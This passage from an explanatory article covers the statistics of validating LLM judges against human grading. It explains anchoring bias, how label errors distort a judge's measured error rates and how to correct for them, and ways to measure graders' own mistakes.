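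The recheck can't settle the question because it covered only disagreements. Any case where a grader accepted a wrong verdict counted as an agreement, so the independent grader never saw it. The evidence leans only slightly towards anchoring, because the two conditions used different topics.

A better experiment would randomly assign graders to see the verdicts or not, give both groups the same sentences, and include some deliberately wrong verdicts. Anchoring would be present if graders accepted the wrong verdicts more often than unaided graders made the same mistakes. The team could then weigh that harm against any increase in the number of real errors graders caught when the verdict was right.

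Anchoring is difficult to check for afterwards. For *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had 201 recommended titles labelled by whether they existed in a catalogue, using a form that displayed an LLM judge's verdict. A later round hid the verdict for 59 of the titles, and 94.9% of their labels stayed the same. However, the second form also offered partly different catalogue entries to choose from, and all three changed labels involved those entries. The sample was also small, with only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Ravikumar concludes that the two sets of labels agree closely but that anchoring may still have occurred.

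Until somebody runs a better experiment, a team should measure an LLM judge against marks that graders gave before seeing its verdict. If the graders then revise their marks, the team can keep both versions.

### How wrong labels distort a judge's error rates

Suppose a pipeline produces 800 good outputs and 200 bad ones. A judge passes 95% of the good outputs and fails 90% of the bad ones, so its true sensitivity is 0.95 and its true specificity is 0.90. The human grader passes 95% of the good outputs but fails only 80% of the bad ones. The judge's mistakes and the grader's are unrelated.

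| Output | Gold label | Number | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | 760 | 722 | 38 |
| Bad | Pass | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Good | Fail | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Bad | Fail | 160 | 16 | 144 |

The human pass rate is exactly right because the 40 good outputs that the grader failed balance the 40 bad ones it passed, but the judge's measured rates are badly wrong. Its sensitivity appears to be 726/800 = 0.91, and its specificity 146/200 = 0.73. Of the 54 bad outputs that the judge seems to have missed, 38 are good outputs that the grader failed.

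Fails suffer more because they are rarer: 40 mistakes are a twentieth of the gold passes but a fifth of the gold fails.

To correct the rates, let *u* be the share of gold passes that are really good, here 760/800 = 0.95, and *v* the share of gold fails that are really bad, here 160/200 = 0.80. If *s*′ and *c*′ are the measured sensitivity and specificity, then

*J* = (*s*′ + *c*′ − 1) / (*u* + *v* − 1)

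*s* = 1 − *c*′ + *vJ*

*c* = 1 − *s*′ + *uJ*.

In the example, *J* = 0.6375/0.75 = 0.85, which recovers *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.90. A team can estimate *u* and *v* by regrading random samples of its gold passes and gold fails with a more reliable method, such as review by a specialist who has the source documents and plenty of time.

Label errors also make the Rogan–Gladen correction for pass rates less accurate. Suppose the team keeps using the measured rates of 0.91 and 0.73, and later only half of the pipeline's outputs are good. The judge will pass 52.5% of all outputs, and the correction, calculated from the unrounded rates, will estimate a pass rate of 40% instead of the true 50%.

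In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) avoided human grading errors in their experiments by using multiple-choice questions with answer keys. Their main formula, like Rogan and Gladen's, assumes that the reference labels are correct. Even with correct labels, only six of 56 model-judge pairs on MMLU-Pro could have reduced the amount of human grading needed.

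The correction for wrong labels assumes that the judge and the grader make mistakes independently of each other, both among good outputs and among bad ones. This is often false. The judge and the grader may both overrate long answers or follow the same faulty rubric, and a grader who has seen the judge's verdict may copy its mistakes.

In the worst case, all the judge's mistakes fall on outputs that the grader also got wrong. The judge's true rates are still 0.95 and 0.90, but its measured sensitivity is 0.975 and its measured specificity is 1. The correction moves both further from the true rates, to impossible values of 1.04 for sensitivity and 1.26 for specificity. A team that gets an impossible rate at least knows something is wrong, but milder overlap produces rates that are too high and still believable.

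Ravikumar found a clear case of shared error in an earlier round of labelling. The labeller chose from catalogue entries that the matching program under test had retrieved. If the program failed to find the right entry, the labeller never saw it, so the program appeared to miss nothing. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search, which still shared some of its method with the programs being tested.

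### Do human labels still deserve gold status?

Human labels are hard to improve on for a 150-word summary that graders can check against a transcript, but the case against them is stronger for long answers and expert work. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that people disagree too much, miss subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that confirm their own false beliefs. They cite agreement of 66% and 63% on two well-known sets of human preferences.

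The researchers also tested graders' consistency by having them compare pairs of answers and checking whether their preferences held when the order was reversed. On the harder questions, 33% of human preferences did not hold. The best models tested were more consistent, though they still failed on nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Consistency alone, however, is not enough to make a grader's judgments ground truth.

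In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a research organisation, compared model graders with a small pilot group of nonexperts. The best simple method, which gave the model a single rubric, was at least as accurate as the nonexperts and cost less than a thousandth as much. A team that would otherwise hire nonexperts to grade biology answers therefore has little reason to treat their grades as ground truth.

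But consistency doesn't make a judge accurate, since one that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. The harder questions also used six answers from the same model, so many pairs were probably close to ties, where a changed preference matters little. The studies that favour models still rely on people. The RAND researchers measured accuracy against expert grades, and the evidence that GPT-4o outdid the TREC graders came from another human grader. These results are a good reason to replace careless or unqualified grading with better grading, but they don't show that a team can do without a human standard.

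Using specialists is an obvious improvement but not a complete solution. Dev and colleagues advise checking model graders against specialists before use. In the Japanese adaptation, a specialist selected or rewrote every criterion, but for 6.4% of the criteria, at least one of two other physicians still wanted changes. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when grading within their own specialty, but the test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases assigned.

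Source checking would probably prevent more errors for less money. Graders would have had difficulty making many of the TREC mistakes if they had had to copy the supporting words from the passage before marking a sentence as supported. A grader who marks "no support" has nothing to copy, so a second person could search the passage again for support for those sentences only. For medical answers, graders could instead cite the guideline that makes a dose right or wrong.

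Narrower criteria help when the smaller question has a factual answer. "Does the summary give the dose in the transcript?" is easier to grade reliably than "Is the summary accurate?" But physicians in HealthBench judged one criterion at a time and still disagreed on more than a fifth of the judgements. Even with a narrow question, graders may have to decide what counts as enough context. Splitting a rubric may also make LLM judges less accurate than using it whole, as Dev and colleagues found.

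Teams can measure their graders' errors by mixing in outputs whose quality they already know. Known-good outputs show how often graders reject good work. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of human-written changes. But it is hard to find work that is certainly good. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians write answers to 285 medical cases, and other physicians graded them against 30 criteria per case. The answers met an average of only 34% of the criteria. The rubrics probably included far more than a doctor would normally write, since it is unlikely that the physicians left out two-thirds of what they should have written. A team that required answers to meet all 30 criteria would be holding its pipeline to a standard that practising physicians don't meet.

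Planting known errors in outputs is an easy way to estimate how many errors graders catch. A clinic can take 40 sound summaries, change one dose in each and mix them in with the rest. If graders catch 32, they catch about 80% of wrong doses, though they may do better or worse on other faults. The catch rate is also a rough starting point for correcting the judge's measured rates. The planted errors should resemble the model's own, because a dose of 500 mg changed to 5,000 mg is much easier to spot than one changed to 250 mg.

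Graders also need enough time. Feng and colleagues found that graduate-level researchers took 7.3 minutes to compare two answers that clearly differed in quality, and 10.4 minutes when the answers were similar. The Japanese project budgeted 15 minutes for each reviewer to check a consultation, review about 13 criteria and decide whether a response met them, or little more than a minute per criterion. None of these studies tested whether longer sessions would have changed the grades. A team could test this by splitting the outputs randomly in half, planting the same errors in both halves, giving graders twice as long on one half, and comparing how many errors they catch in each.
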